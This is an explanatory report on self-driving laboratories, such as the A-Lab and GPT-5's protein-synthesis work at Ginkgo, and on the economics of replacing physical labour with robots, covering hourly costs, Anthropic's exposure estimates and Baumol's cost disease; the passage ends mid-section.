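Suppose a laboratory makes a battery material by baking a mixture of powders, and nobody knows the best temperature. Software picks a temperature, a machine weighs and mixes the powders, and a robot arm puts the mixture in a furnace. After the mixture cools, another arm carries it to an instrument that measures the yield, the share of the powder that has turned into the right material. The software records the result and picks the next temperature.

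Automated laboratories usually make this choice with a numerical method such as Bayesian optimisation. The software predicts the yield of every untested option, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and gives each option a score:

score = predicted yield + *κ* × uncertainty.

The researchers choose the number *κ*. The higher it is, the more the software explores instead of staying close to what has already worked.

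Suppose that, before any tests, the software predicts a 40% yield at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In its model, the yields at any two temperatures have a correlation *ρ* that halves for every 100 °C between them. The first test, at 700 °C, gives a yield of 60%. For every other temperature, the predicted yield becomes 40 + *ρ*(60 − 40) percent and the standard deviation becomes 20√(1 − *ρ*²) percentage points.

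| Temperature | *ρ* | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score if *κ* = 1 | Score if *κ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 °C | 0.71 | 54.1 | 14.1 | 68.3 | 82.4 |
| 800 °C | 0.50 | 50.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 84.6 |
| 900 °C | 0.25 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 64.4 | 83.7 |

The software tries 750 °C next if *κ* is 1 and 800 °C if *κ* is 2. If *κ* is 2 and the run at 800 °C yields 72%, the same calculation now gives 900 °C a score of about 91 and 750 °C about 88, so the software tries 900 °C. If that yields only 30%, it goes back to 750 °C.

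Software that chooses which experiments to run can greatly reduce the number needed. The survey *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) includes CAMEO, a system that uses Bayesian methods to search for new inorganic materials. In 2020 CAMEO searched 177 compositions for a better computer-memory material and found one after 19 rounds of measurement, in ten hours instead of an estimated 90. The researchers had already made all the samples, so CAMEO reduced measuring time but not preparation time.

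Bayesian optimisation uses no chemistry beyond what researchers build into it. A language model's training data may include the fact that one of the powders melts at 780 °C, and the model can suggest an ingredient that nobody had listed. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, let language models control a machine that deposits thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The models had to test both conditions they predicted would fail and conditions they predicted would work, and to keep a written explanation up to date. In 18 experiments they made highly crystalline films, the best of which grew between 650 and 690 °C. Bayesian optimisation would not have produced the explanation, though a single run can't show whether it would have needed more experiments.

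### The A-Lab and its critics

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, became famous in November 2023, when its builders announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. They have since withdrawn part of that claim.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make 57 compounds that people had selected from databases of calculated materials. Software trained on about 33,000 published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. If none gave a yield above 50%, a second program identified which reactions had gone wrong and chose different starting powders. The paper reports 353 attempts and, in the corrected version, 36 successes. Thirty of these came from the recipes based on published work, and only six came from recipes revised after earlier failures.

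The robots also allowed more experiments at once, because each of the four furnaces held up to eight samples. The laboratory averaged about 21 attempts a day. When it opened, Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* mentioned 200 samples a day. The chemistry partly limited the pace, since a sample baked at 900 °C spent about seven hours heating up and baking before it began to cool. Szymanski and colleagues say that longer baking could have made the products purer, and they attribute 11 of the 17 clear failures to slow reactions.

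The dispute was over how the A-Lab identified its products. It fired X-rays at each powder and compared the pattern of peaks with those expected from known and predicted compounds. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the 43 claimed successes, including two added with human help, and concluded that none was a new material. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had assumed that each element had its own positions. The two arrangements can produce X-ray patterns too similar to tell apart, so a good match didn't prove that the A-Lab had made the predicted material.

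Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, conceded in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. His team then re-analysed all the patterns by hand. Their *Author Correction* confirms 36 of 40 reported successes, calls the other four inconclusive, and drops one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. It also clarifies that "new" meant new to the software, not necessarily to science. The team still counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues count many of those as known materials. On either view, the 17 days showed that robots can make powders but provided weak evidence of discovery.

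The robots mixed, baked and ground the powders well enough, but the most embarrassing errors came from software that interpreted charts, which a person can do at a desk. This would surprise people who expect physical work to be automated last.

### OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians burst bacteria open and mix the contents with DNA and other chemicals, and the mixture produces whichever protein the DNA encodes. The cost of the process depends on the recipe, and there are far too many possible recipes to test them all.

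In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to find a cheap recipe for a green fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because it glows. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, each plate holding 78 recipes in four copies, plus reference samples. A program rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Machines at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm (usually for 20 hours) and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round.

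The project ran for six rounds over six months and tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. Only two of the 480 plates in the main rounds had serious design errors. In one case, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and filled every well with nothing but two sugars.

Most of the gain in speed came from running so many experiments at once. There is little evidence that GPT-5 needed fewer experiments than a conventional search, because Smith and colleagues didn't run one alongside it. The biggest improvement also came just after GPT-5 gained access to the web, data-analysis software and the paper describing the previous record, and Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. GPT-5 still deserves some of the credit, since it had suggested several of the record recipe's important ingredients before it saw that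 paper.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science. The project took six months, but its six rounds each involved only 20 hours of unavoidable waiting, or five days in total. Much of the remaining time presumably went on working through hundreds of plates and improving the ingredients. The laboratory was getting faster, as the last three rounds took two months.

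The saving in labour was large but incomplete. Smith and colleagues write that people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. According to their methods, though, Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instructions for the machines, bought the new ingredients that GPT-5 requested, and made the bacterial extract. They also tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests.

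### Laboratories in 2026

Periodic Labs, a company founded by former OpenAI and Google researchers, has started with the A-Lab's weak point, the interpretation of X-ray patterns. One of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, co-authored the A-Lab study. The company trained its first model, Periodic Neon, to interpret these patterns using data from its own laboratory. The model did better than GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). If it does as well on other laboratories' samples, it could take over much of the analysis that Ceder's team had to redo by hand. That would save skilled labour but would not make any experiment faster.

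At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers connected language models to Eve, a robot built for drug discovery. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes how the system analyzed the genome and metabolism of yeast, along with earlier research, then proposed questions, recommended experiments and evaluated the results. This goes a step further than the A-Lab and Ginkgo, where people had set the goals. Eve's developers nonetheless expect such systems to assist scientists for now, with people setting priorities and taking responsibility for ethics.

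The larger projects are harder to judge. Lila Sciences is building what it calls AI Science Factories, where, according to *LILA’s ADVANCED AI*, every experiment also provides training data for the company's models. A profile republished by Lila Sciences (2026) describes its new antibodies as an early proof of concept. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain, with superconductors among its first targets. In the US, SLAC (2026), a national laboratory, won government funding in October for automated research on catalysts. None of these announcements shows how many experiments the machines can save or how many people they can replace.

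AI proposes materials much faster than laboratories can make them. Google DeepMind's GNoME project had predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals by 2023. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven language models searched for insulating materials that would help cool computer chips. All seven found candidates that looked good in calculations, with the best model averaging four per run. Only one of all these candidates had a plausible route for making it. Better AI could therefore increase the demand for laboratory work, whether people or machines do it.

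### What people still do

Most of the remaining physical work is fetching, filling and cleaning. At the A-Lab, people loaded the vials, crucibles and bottles of powder before each series of experiments, and washed the sample holders when the clean ones ran out. Ginkgo's staff did similar work with liquids three years later. None of the systems described here has fully automated this work. This kind of handling is difficult for robots, and a person can do a day's worth in one visit.

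Repairs are less predictable. Hardware errors at the A-Lab's stations averaged 3.9% over a year and a half. If each sample had a 3.9% chance of an error at each of three stations, about one in nine would hit at least one error. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack, a spill or an empty bottle can still stop the A-Lab at night. An alert wakes a graduate student, who checks the cameras and tries to solve the problem remotely.

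Software is beginning to take over the job of noticing errors in automated laboratories. Most robots in these laboratories carry out their movements without checking whether they worked. Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) presents a system that uses cameras and an AI model to locate equipment and detect errors as they happen, so that a robot can adjust. That should help with a misplaced vial, but someone still has to repair a motor by hand when spilled powder gets into it.

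People also step in when samples are difficult to process. At the A-Lab, researchers ground up some of the failed samples by hand and baked them again at higher temperatures, which produced two more of the target compounds. The original laboratory couldn't handle powders that react with air. A newer version works inside a sealed glovebox and can make some of these materials, but *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes the measurements as only semi-automated.

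Spotting faulty measurements has changed the most. In the first round at Ginkgo, GPT-5 wrote in its laboratory notebook that copies of the same recipe were giving very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. People then ran tests at the bench, found solutions that were forming solids or were too concentrated to dispense accurately, and changed them. The typical spread fell to 17%.

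Ginkgo also left its staff the task of turning a scientist's plan into machine instructions. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AutoLabs to generate such instructions from ordinary language, and tested it on five chemistry procedures of increasing difficulty. R&D World reports that it reliably loaded the instructions for the first four, but the robot could fully carry out only two of the five.

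### Laboratory jobs

There is little direct evidence on how automated laboratories have affected employment. Their builders say they want robots to take over researchers' most laborious tasks, according to *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026). Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. At that speed, an institution that wanted the same number of experiments as before would need far fewer people at the bench, but one that wanted 100 times as many might not.

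Hospital laboratories have used machines to analyse blood samples since the late 1950s, and in many large hospitals conveyor belts now carry the tubes from one machine to the next. The US still employs more than 300,000 clinical laboratory technologists and technicians, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to grow slightly by 2034. Testing became cheap and doctors ordered far more of it, which kept people in work, much as cheaper branches did for bank tellers until online banking arrived. Cheaper experiments might also preserve jobs in research laboratories, since most scientists have more ideas than they can afford to test.

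At Ginkgo, labour is already a small share of costs. Smith and colleagues say that chemicals and disposable supplies cost more than staff in an automated laboratory. Replacing the few people who still load the machines would therefore save little, so they might keep their jobs for years even if a robot could do the work. The low spending on labour also means that few of these jobs remain.

AI might also change who can do bench work. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology procedures. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence, so there was no sign that AI helped people complete it. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference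 could be due to chance.

That is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. But it does suggest that knowing the steps was only part of the problem. Someone who has never grown cells may not realise that a cloudy flask is worth mentioning to a chatbot, which can't see it. Developers are trying to fix this with smart glasses. LabOS, from researchers at Stanford and Princeton, lets an AI model watch the person's hands and point out mistakes. If such guidance works well, laboratories would still need people, but they could hire ones with less training and would have less reason to pay extra for experience.

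### Workshops, test tracks and fields

Experiments on liquids in plates are among the easiest physical experiments to automate. The wells are always in the same places, drops of the same solution are much alike, and an instrument can measure a whole plate at once. A robot arm only has to grip the plate, which is a standard size. Powders are harder to handle because they vary in density, hardness, particle size and flow. Removing a worn pump seal that has stuck to its housing is harder still.

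Even results from plates may not hold under slightly different conditions. The $422 recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the small tubes but only 0.29 grams in the 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid in the wells. When Smith and colleagues tried another of their best recipes on 12 proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard test. An engineer who tests thousands of small rubber discs faces the same risk, since the rubber that does best as a disc may not do best as a seal.

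On test tracks, machines have sometimes replaced people more easily than in laboratories. In 2013 Ford began using robots to drive trucks over its roughest test surfaces, which were so punishing that it had to limit how often people drove on them. The robots could do more runs in a day, which also made testing faster. But this works for a repeated route on a closed track, and a mechanic still has to find the fault when a truck breaks down.

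In field trials, drones can photograph hundreds of plots of wheat in an hour, and special harvesters weigh the grain from each plot as they cut it. These machines take over much of the measuring but can't shorten the growing season. Bayesian optimisation is less useful when a breeder gets only one round a year.

The software that chooses experiments is the easiest part of an automated laboratory to use elsewhere, because it doesn't have to handle anything. For the pump seal, each round took 31 hours of human work, or 186 hours over six rounds. People spent seven of the 31 hours checking the rig, and replacing those checks with sensors would cut the total to 144 hours. If better choices of experiment halved the number of rounds and the work in each stayed the same, the total would fall to 93 hours. The machinist and the technician could therefore lose more work to software that plans the tests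 than to sensors that monitor them, unless cheaper development led the company to take on more projects.

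## What robots can do and what they can do more cheaply than people

A company will give a technician's work to a robot only if the robot costs less. *What work can robots do?*, which Anthropic published at the end of September 2026, estimates that the share of Americans' work that today's robots could do is about a hundred times the share they could do more cheaply than people.

### How Anthropic measured it

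The Japanese technology writer 中村 (2026) explains in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* that Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to analyse jobs and estimate how long each task takes, whether robots can do it, and what that would cost. The study covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, according to 최. Some of the estimates of what robots can do are based on examples of similar work.

Each physical task gets one of four grades: robots can't do it anywhere, can do it only in settings built for them, can also do it in moderately orderly settings, or can do it even in unpredictable ones. Anthropic then weighted the tasks by working time, so a task that takes up a tenth of the hours in an occupation with 2% of the country's workers counts for 0.2%.

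Physical tasks fill 46% of US working time. Robots can do 74% of that, or 34% of all working time, but about two-thirds of the 34% is in places built for robots, as the investor Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, points out. Work that robots can do in unpredictable places makes up only about 1% of the total. These figures imply roughly the following division:

| Kind of work | Share of US working time |
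|---|---|
| Not physical | 54% |
| Physical, and robots can't do it in any setting | 12% |
| Physical, and robots can do it only in settings built for them | 23% |
| Physical, and robots can do it in moderately orderly settings | 10% |
| Physical, and robots can do it even in unpredictable settings | 1% |

The 23% figure is hard to interpret because it depends on whether employers can rebuild the workplace. A furniture factory can move its machines and put every part in a tray, but a plumbing firm can't rebuild its customers' bathrooms.

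Anthropic finds that robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks. In the US, which has about 160 million workers, that is about as much work as half a million people do. People are still cheaper for more than 99% of the work that robots could do.

The study rates only the work that people still do, so the 0.3% doesn't measure how much robots have already taken over. Spot welding on car bodies, for example, takes up hardly any of people's working time now because car makers gave most of it to robots decades ago. When a robot becomes cheaper than a person for some task, employers tend to buy it, and the task disappears from people's jobs. The 0.3% is therefore work that employers could profitably automate today but haven't yet, and it could stay small even while robots took over a lot of work.

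### Exposed and unexposed jobs

Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to today's robots. 최 mentions taxi drivers and the people who pack and move goods. Nursing and general repair are not highly exposed, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled settings. A robot would apparently fail at most of a home boiler technician's work even in a purpose-built workshop, so the difficulty of the job doesn't seem to come mostly from working in people's houses.

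Workers in jobs exposed to robots are more likely to be men, and have less education and lower pay on average. Career advisers tell roughly this group that manual work is safe. Language models can do much of the work that robots can't, and about 80% of working time is exposed to one or the other. The remaining fifth is either highly interpersonal or requires physical skills that robots don't have, and much of nursing is both.

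A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person, according to 최. An employer could still automate the simplest welds and keep fewer welders for everything else, so some welders could lose their jobs even though automating the whole job is too expensive.

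Robots can do 97% of hand packers' work, and packing is one of the few occupations in which they compete with people on cost. Packers' jobs are therefore less secure than one would expect from the price of a single robot, probably because a warehouse can buy a machine that only folds and seals boxes.

### Fifty years of wages and employment

Anthropic also found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. This is some evidence that exposure eventually leads to job losses, even though robots are cheaper than people for few of today's tasks.

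Factories abroad can often do the same jobs that robots can. US manufacturing workers faced Chinese imports and declining unions as robots spread, so comparing jobs exposed to robots with unexposed ones can't fully separate the effects of robots from those other causes. Anthropic warned in its earlier report on language models that trade policy and the business cycle can make employment trends harder to interpret.

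Studies that measure actual robot use disagree about its effect on employment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that between 1990 and 2007, each extra industrial robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries over nearly the same years and found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. Both results fit Anthropic's finding, since exposed jobs can shrink without total employment falling.

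### What a robot costs per hour

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, an article by Minevich and the venture investor Navin Chaddha (2026), shows that much of the difference comes from which costs are included. The $2 estimate, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but not the robot itself.

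A fuller version adds up three costs:

cost per hour = *P*/(*L* × *H*) + *r* + *m* × *w*.

Here *P* is the price of buying and installing the robot, *L* is its life in years, *H* is the number of hours of useful work it does each year, and *r* is the hourly cost of power, maintenance and software. The last term is the cost of supervision, where *m* is the share of a person's time each robot takes up and *w* is that person's hourly cost. If the robot does only a fraction *s* of the work a person does in an hour, the employer has to divide the whole sum by *s* to compare it with a wage.

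Minevich's example is a $90,000 robot that lasts five years and works 2,000 hours a year. The hardware costs $9 an hour, and maintenance and other expenses bring the total to about $12. If the robot works only 1,000 hours a year, the hardware costs $18 an hour.

The bank JPMorgan estimates that a humanoid robot costs $10 to $12 an hour, but that two currently do the work of one person, so the robots cost $20 to $24 for each hour of a person's work they replace. Supervision can add to this. If a person who costs $30 an hour supervises four of the $12 robots, each robot costs $19.50 an hour. If each robot also works at half a person's speed, the employer pays $39 for work that a person would do in an hour, which is more than the $30 the supervisor costs.

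The best public figures come from Agility Robotics, whose two-legged robot Digit mostly carries plastic bins in warehouses and factories. Agility published them in a filing for its merger with a listed company, so it was addressing investors, but false statements in such a filing can lead to lawsuits. It estimates that its next robot will cost about $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. At 2,000 hours a year that is $40 an hour, and at 4,000 hours it is $20. Agility assumes that a worker costs $30 an hour, including benefits and taxes. The robot therefore breaks even at

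$80,000 / $30 ≈ 2,700 hours a year.

The break-even point is about 2,650 hours a year, or a shift and a third, which many warehouses could easily provide. But this assumes the robot works as fast as the person. At half speed, the break-even point doubles to about 5,300 hours, or nearly 15 hours a day, every day of the year.

The research organisation Epoch AI says that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but argues that a robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day. That depends a lot on how slow the robot is. The table shows how much it costs for Agility's robot to match one hour of a person's work.

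| Robot's speed | 2,000 hours a year | 4,000 hours a year | 7,300 hours a year (20 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | $40 | $20 | $11 |
| Half | $80 | $40 | $22 |
| One third | $120 | $60 | $33 |
| One tenth | $400 | $200 | $110 |

A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day, every day, still costs slightly more than the $30 worker. The real cost would probably be higher, since a robot that works 36,500 hours in five years will need more repairs than one that works 10,000.

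The local wage matters just as much. A year has 8,760 hours, so even a robot that worked nonstop at full human speed would cost about $9 an hour. Such a robot couldn't save money in a country where a packer costs $5 an hour.

### Packers, dishwashers and test rigs

Restaurant dishwashers are harder to replace with robots than warehouse packers, both because the objects they handle are harder to grip than cartons and because the job takes fewer hours a year. If a restaurant pays someone $20 an hour, including taxes, to wash up for six hours a day, 300 days a year, it spends $36,000 a year. To save the restaurant money, a robot that did the whole job equally fast would have to cost less than half of what Agility expects its robot to cost. A warehouse that runs two shifts at $30 an hour pays $120,000 a year to staff one packing station, so it can afford a much more expensive machine.

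A slow robot would also fall behind during dinner. The restaurant would need a second robot, or enough extra plates to leave most of the washing for the night, when there is more time. Plates are cheap, so washing overnight might well be how dishwashing robots first become worth buying. But few small kitchens have room for several hundred extra plates.

The time a robot would spend idle also protects the pump-seal technician's job. Fitting and removing a seal takes about eight hours in every seven-week round, or roughly 60 hours a year for each rig. A robot that cost $80,000 a year and did only this work on one rig would cost more than $1,300 an hour. A laboratory with 50 rigs could use it for 3,000 hours a year, at about $27 an hour, slightly less than Agility's $30 worker.

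A slow test can therefore protect a job by leaving a robot with too little work to justify its cost. This protection is strongest in small laboratories, and it depends on the robot being unable to do other work between tests. A technician can spend the other six weeks repairing pumps, but this advantage disappears if robots become equally versatile.

### Is a 10% share really forty years away?

Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10% of job tasks. Palihapitiya reports that robot costs would have to fall by about 70% to reach that point, and that the past rate is about 3% a year. After 40 years at that rate, costs would be 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of their present level.

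A 20% fall in prices, which would take about seven years, would raise the share only from 0.3% to 0.8%. Most of the increase to 10% would come later, as costs fell below wages for much larger groups of tasks.

The calculation assumes that wages and the content of jobs stay fixed. If pay rose by 1% a year while robot costs fell by 3%, the wait would shrink from 40 years to about 30. Employers might also redesign jobs around robots, as Amazon did when it had robots bring shelves to the pickers. That could make robots cheaper than people for work that would be too expensive to automate in its present form.

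The 3% figure is more doubtful because it describes a period when most robots were factory arms, which manufacturers had been making for decades. Goldman Sachs estimated in early 2024 that the cost of making a humanoid robot had fallen by about 40% in a year. The Chinese company Unitree put its G1 humanoid on sale for $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller one, the R1, for $5,900 in 2025.

However, those prices are a poor guide to the cost of paid work. The R1 is about 1.2 metres tall, weighs 25 kilograms and can't do a warehouse job. Agility's estimate of $400,000 is nearly 70 times the R1's price because it covers five years of use of a machine strong enough to carry heavy bins all day.

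Learning curves give another way to test the forecast. For many products, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. For solar panels, that percentage has been about 20%. At that rate, a 70% fall takes 5.4 doublings (0.8⁵·⁴ ≈ 0.3), so the total must grow to about 42 times its current size. Manufacturers have made several million factory arms, and customers install only about half a million a year, so a 70% fall would take centuries at the present pace. Humanoids are much newer. If manufacturers had made 50,000 of them, the total would need to reach about 2.1 million, which a few large factories could achieve within several years.

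But manufacturers would have to sell those robots, and most of the first million would cost their buyers more than workers do. Hardware is also only part of the cost of a robot's work. If it is half, even free hardware would reduce the total by only 50%. A 70% reduction would also require robots that are faster, more reliable or easier to supervise.

Recent progress in AI gives some reason to expect that. Figure says that adding videos of people to its robot's training data raised the share of tasks the robot finished from 9% to 56% in 30 homes that were new to it. That reduces the cost per finished task by 84% with the same hardware. The result is the company's own, and a robot that leaves almost half its tasks unfinished is not ready to be sold as a housekeeper. But cheaper motors could not have produced such a large saving so quickly.

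In Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times as fast as before and the share reaches 10% around 2040. That would require costs to fall by an average of about 8% a year. The cost of humanoids could plausibly fall that fast, because few exist and their software is improving quickly. Forty years looks too long, unless supervision and installation are most of the cost and hardly get cheaper.

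Palihapitiya, who writes for investors in such companies, says AI could make the gap close faster. Anthropic's interest is less direct, since it sells the AI models that some robots now use.

### Can an AI judge cost?

Claude can easily find wages and list prices. The cost of installing a robot in a particular warehouse is harder to find, because installers give private quotes and seldom publish what went wrong. Claude's estimates presumably draw on what people have written about robots. Makers' announcements would tend to understate the cost of robots, and old articles would overstate it.

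If costs fall by 3% a year, they take 23 years to halve, so an error in the same direction across all of Claude's estimates would change the timing a lot. The 10% share would be about 17 years away if the estimates were all twice what they should be, and 62 years away if they were all half what they should be.

Even random errors could distort the 0.3% figure. If robots were cheaper for one task in 1,000 and Claude wrongly judged them cheaper for two others, the study would report 0.3%, but two of the three tasks counted would be errors. The 34% figure is much less sensitive because errors in both directions would largely cancel out. Anthropic could check the cost estimates by asking several installation firms to quote for a random sample of 100 tasks, though a sample that small would probably contain no task for which a robot is cheaper.

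Robots are still unlikely to be cheaper than people for most physical work. If they were, many more warehouses would be buying them. But these caveats make "well under 1%" a safer description than 0.3%, and the year 2066 too uncertain to base career plans on.

### Robots at work in late 2026

On 21 October 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production of its Optimus humanoid on a line designed to make a million robots a year. Palihapitiya calculates that at full speed the line would match global 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days. At about 2,740 robots a day, that implies 2025 sales were below about 8,200.

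A production line's design capacity is a poor guide to its output. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year. A year later he said that Tesla was not yet using them in its factories in any material way. The million-a-year line will affect workers only if Tesla makes the robots, sells them, and gets them to do useful work. By late 2026 it had only begun making them.

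Sales figures also overstate the number of robots doing paid work, because a robot that dances at a trade fair counts as one sale, just like one that moves bins for 4,000 hours a year. Universities and other researchers have bought many of Unitree's humanoids, and others have appeared in shows or collected training data.

Hours worked are therefore a better measure. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites, including a Toyota factory in Canada. One full-time employee would take about 32 years to work that many hours. The more than half a million hand packers in the US together work that many in less than eight minutes.

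Agility had sales of $1.78 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140.2 million. It also has $300 million in orders from a single customer, but they depend on Agility reaching certain milestones. If each robot brought in the full $400,000, that would be 750 robots. At least one large company therefore seems to expect the robots to pay for themselves, though it probably isn't sure, since it made its orders conditional.

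Specialised robots are much further along. Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, most of which carry shelves or carts and don't need hands. Symbotic, which automates warehouses, had sales of about $2.8 billion in the year to September 2026. Palihapitiya also lists Intuitive's surgical robots, which brought in about $10 billion in 2025. Surgeons control every movement of these robots from a console, so the revenue is evidence that hospitals will pay for precise machines, not that machines are replacing surgeons.

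Investors disagree about which kind of robot will be most successful. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, has raised $1.7 billion for Atoms, a company that makes machines for specific industrial jobs. He thinks humanoids suit "low-scale tasks in human environments". His business depends on this view being right, but the view fits the cost formula, since a machine that does one job quickly for 20 hours a day costs little per hour. Humanoids have an advantage in workplaces such as restaurant kitchens, where there are many small jobs and none would keep a specialised machine busy.

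Robotics start-ups raised a record $33 billion in the first half of 2026, and humanoid makers had raised $11.9 billion in the year to late November. This money will pay for a lot of research and some very large factories, but it is weak evidence about what robots' work costs, because investors can profit from a company's rising valuation long before its robots are profitable.

Human supervision is the cost that outsiders know least about. Robot videos rarely show whether someone off camera took over when the robot got stuck, and manufacturers seldom publish how many robots one person can look after. Even very automated sites need people. Amazon says its next-generation robotic warehouse needs 30% more staff in some roles, including robot maintenance. Those jobs are evidence of new work, but a warehouse can add them and still employ fewer people overall.

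### Safety rules and liability

Factories traditionally keep robot arms behind fences and cut the power when someone opens the gate. A robot that shares a space with people has to limit how hard it could hit them, which usually means moving slowly. Safety rules therefore raise the cost of a robot's work even when they allow it. A rule that halves a robot's speed whenever a person is nearby can double the cost of each task it does during that time.

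Two-legged robots also pose a safety problem because they fall over when they lose power, possibly onto someone, whereas a robot arm on a bench stops safely. Standards bodies have started work on separate requirements for robots that balance. Until customers trust such machines around people, many humanoids will work in areas that people can't enter, where a cheaper robot on wheels could often do the same job.

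Testing the AI model that controls the robot isn't straightforward either. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a gap between written tests and behaviour at the controls, so an insurer or regulator would need test results from the robot itself. A new version of the model could make those results out of date within months.

Laws differ on who pays when a robot injures someone. In the US, a warehouse worker hurt by a robot can often sue the robot's maker but usually not the employer, because workers' compensation covers the injury. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply product liability rules that treat software as a product, so a company that supplies a robot's AI model could be liable for a defect in it. Makers have to pass the expected cost of such claims on to their customers.

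For some tasks, insuring a robot could cost more than the labour it replaces. Suppose a boiler-repair robot cracks a gas valve once in 10,000 repairs, and each accident leads to $1 million in claims on average. Insurance would then have to cost at least $100 per repair. Human technicians sometimes crack valves too, but insurers can use decades of claims to set their premiums. A new robot has no such record, so its insurer would probably charge extra for the uncertainty.

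## What lagging physical tasks do to wages and growth

If AI made desk work almost free while robots stayed slow and expensive, a technician would repair no more boilers a day than before, but each repair might cost far more. A shortage of technicians, cooks and builders might also limit how rich everyone else could become. The size of both effects depends on how well cheap desk work can substitute for scarce physical work, and on how long robots stay slow and expensive.

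### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. Four musicians take as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in Beethoven's lifetime, while a factory worker makes many times as much in an hour as one did then. Factory pay rose with output, and orchestras had to raise pay too or lose their musicians. Economists use the term "cost disease" for this rise in pay and prices in work that has become no more productive. It happens because employers in that work compete for workers with industries that have become more productive.

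Suppose a worker can either make ten radios a day, which sell for $20 each, or repair two boilers. Both jobs pay $200 a day, so the labour for a repair costs $100, the price of five radios. Then a better factory lets the worker make 40 radios a day, and competition cuts their price to $10. Factory pay doubles to $400 a day, so pay for boiler repair has to double too, even though a technician still repairs only two boilers a day. The labour for a repair now costs $200, the price of 20 radios.

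AI could remove one reason wages rise in Baumol's account. Factories still needed workers, so a musician could threaten to leave for a factory job. If AI does desk work with hardly any people, a technician can't threaten to leave for an office job. Pay in physical jobs then rises only if people spend enough of the money they save from cheaper desk work on things that need physical work.

### A ceiling on output

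Economists often describe this with a formula that combines two kinds of work. Let *C* be the amount of cognitive work and *P* the amount of physical work, each equal to 1 today. Output is

*Y* = (0.54 *C*ʳ + 0.46 *P*ʳ)^(1/*r*), with *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

The weight of 0.46 is the share of US working time that Anthropic counts as physical. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. If it is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and the formula becomes

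*Y* = 1 / (0.54/*C* + 0.46/*P*).

Ten times as much cognitive work raises output to 1.95 times its starting level, and a thousand times as much raises it to 2.17 times. This is Amdahl's law again, so even unlimited cognitive work can raise output to at most 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times its starting level. For any elasticity *σ* below one, the ceiling is (1/0.46) raised to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*). The ceiling rises without limit as *σ* approaches one, and there is no ceiling when *σ* is one or above.

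If employers pay physical workers what an extra hour of their work adds to output, and the amount of physical work stays the same, their pay rises by a factor of *Y* to the power 1/*σ*. The table shows what happens when cognitive work grows a hundredfold.

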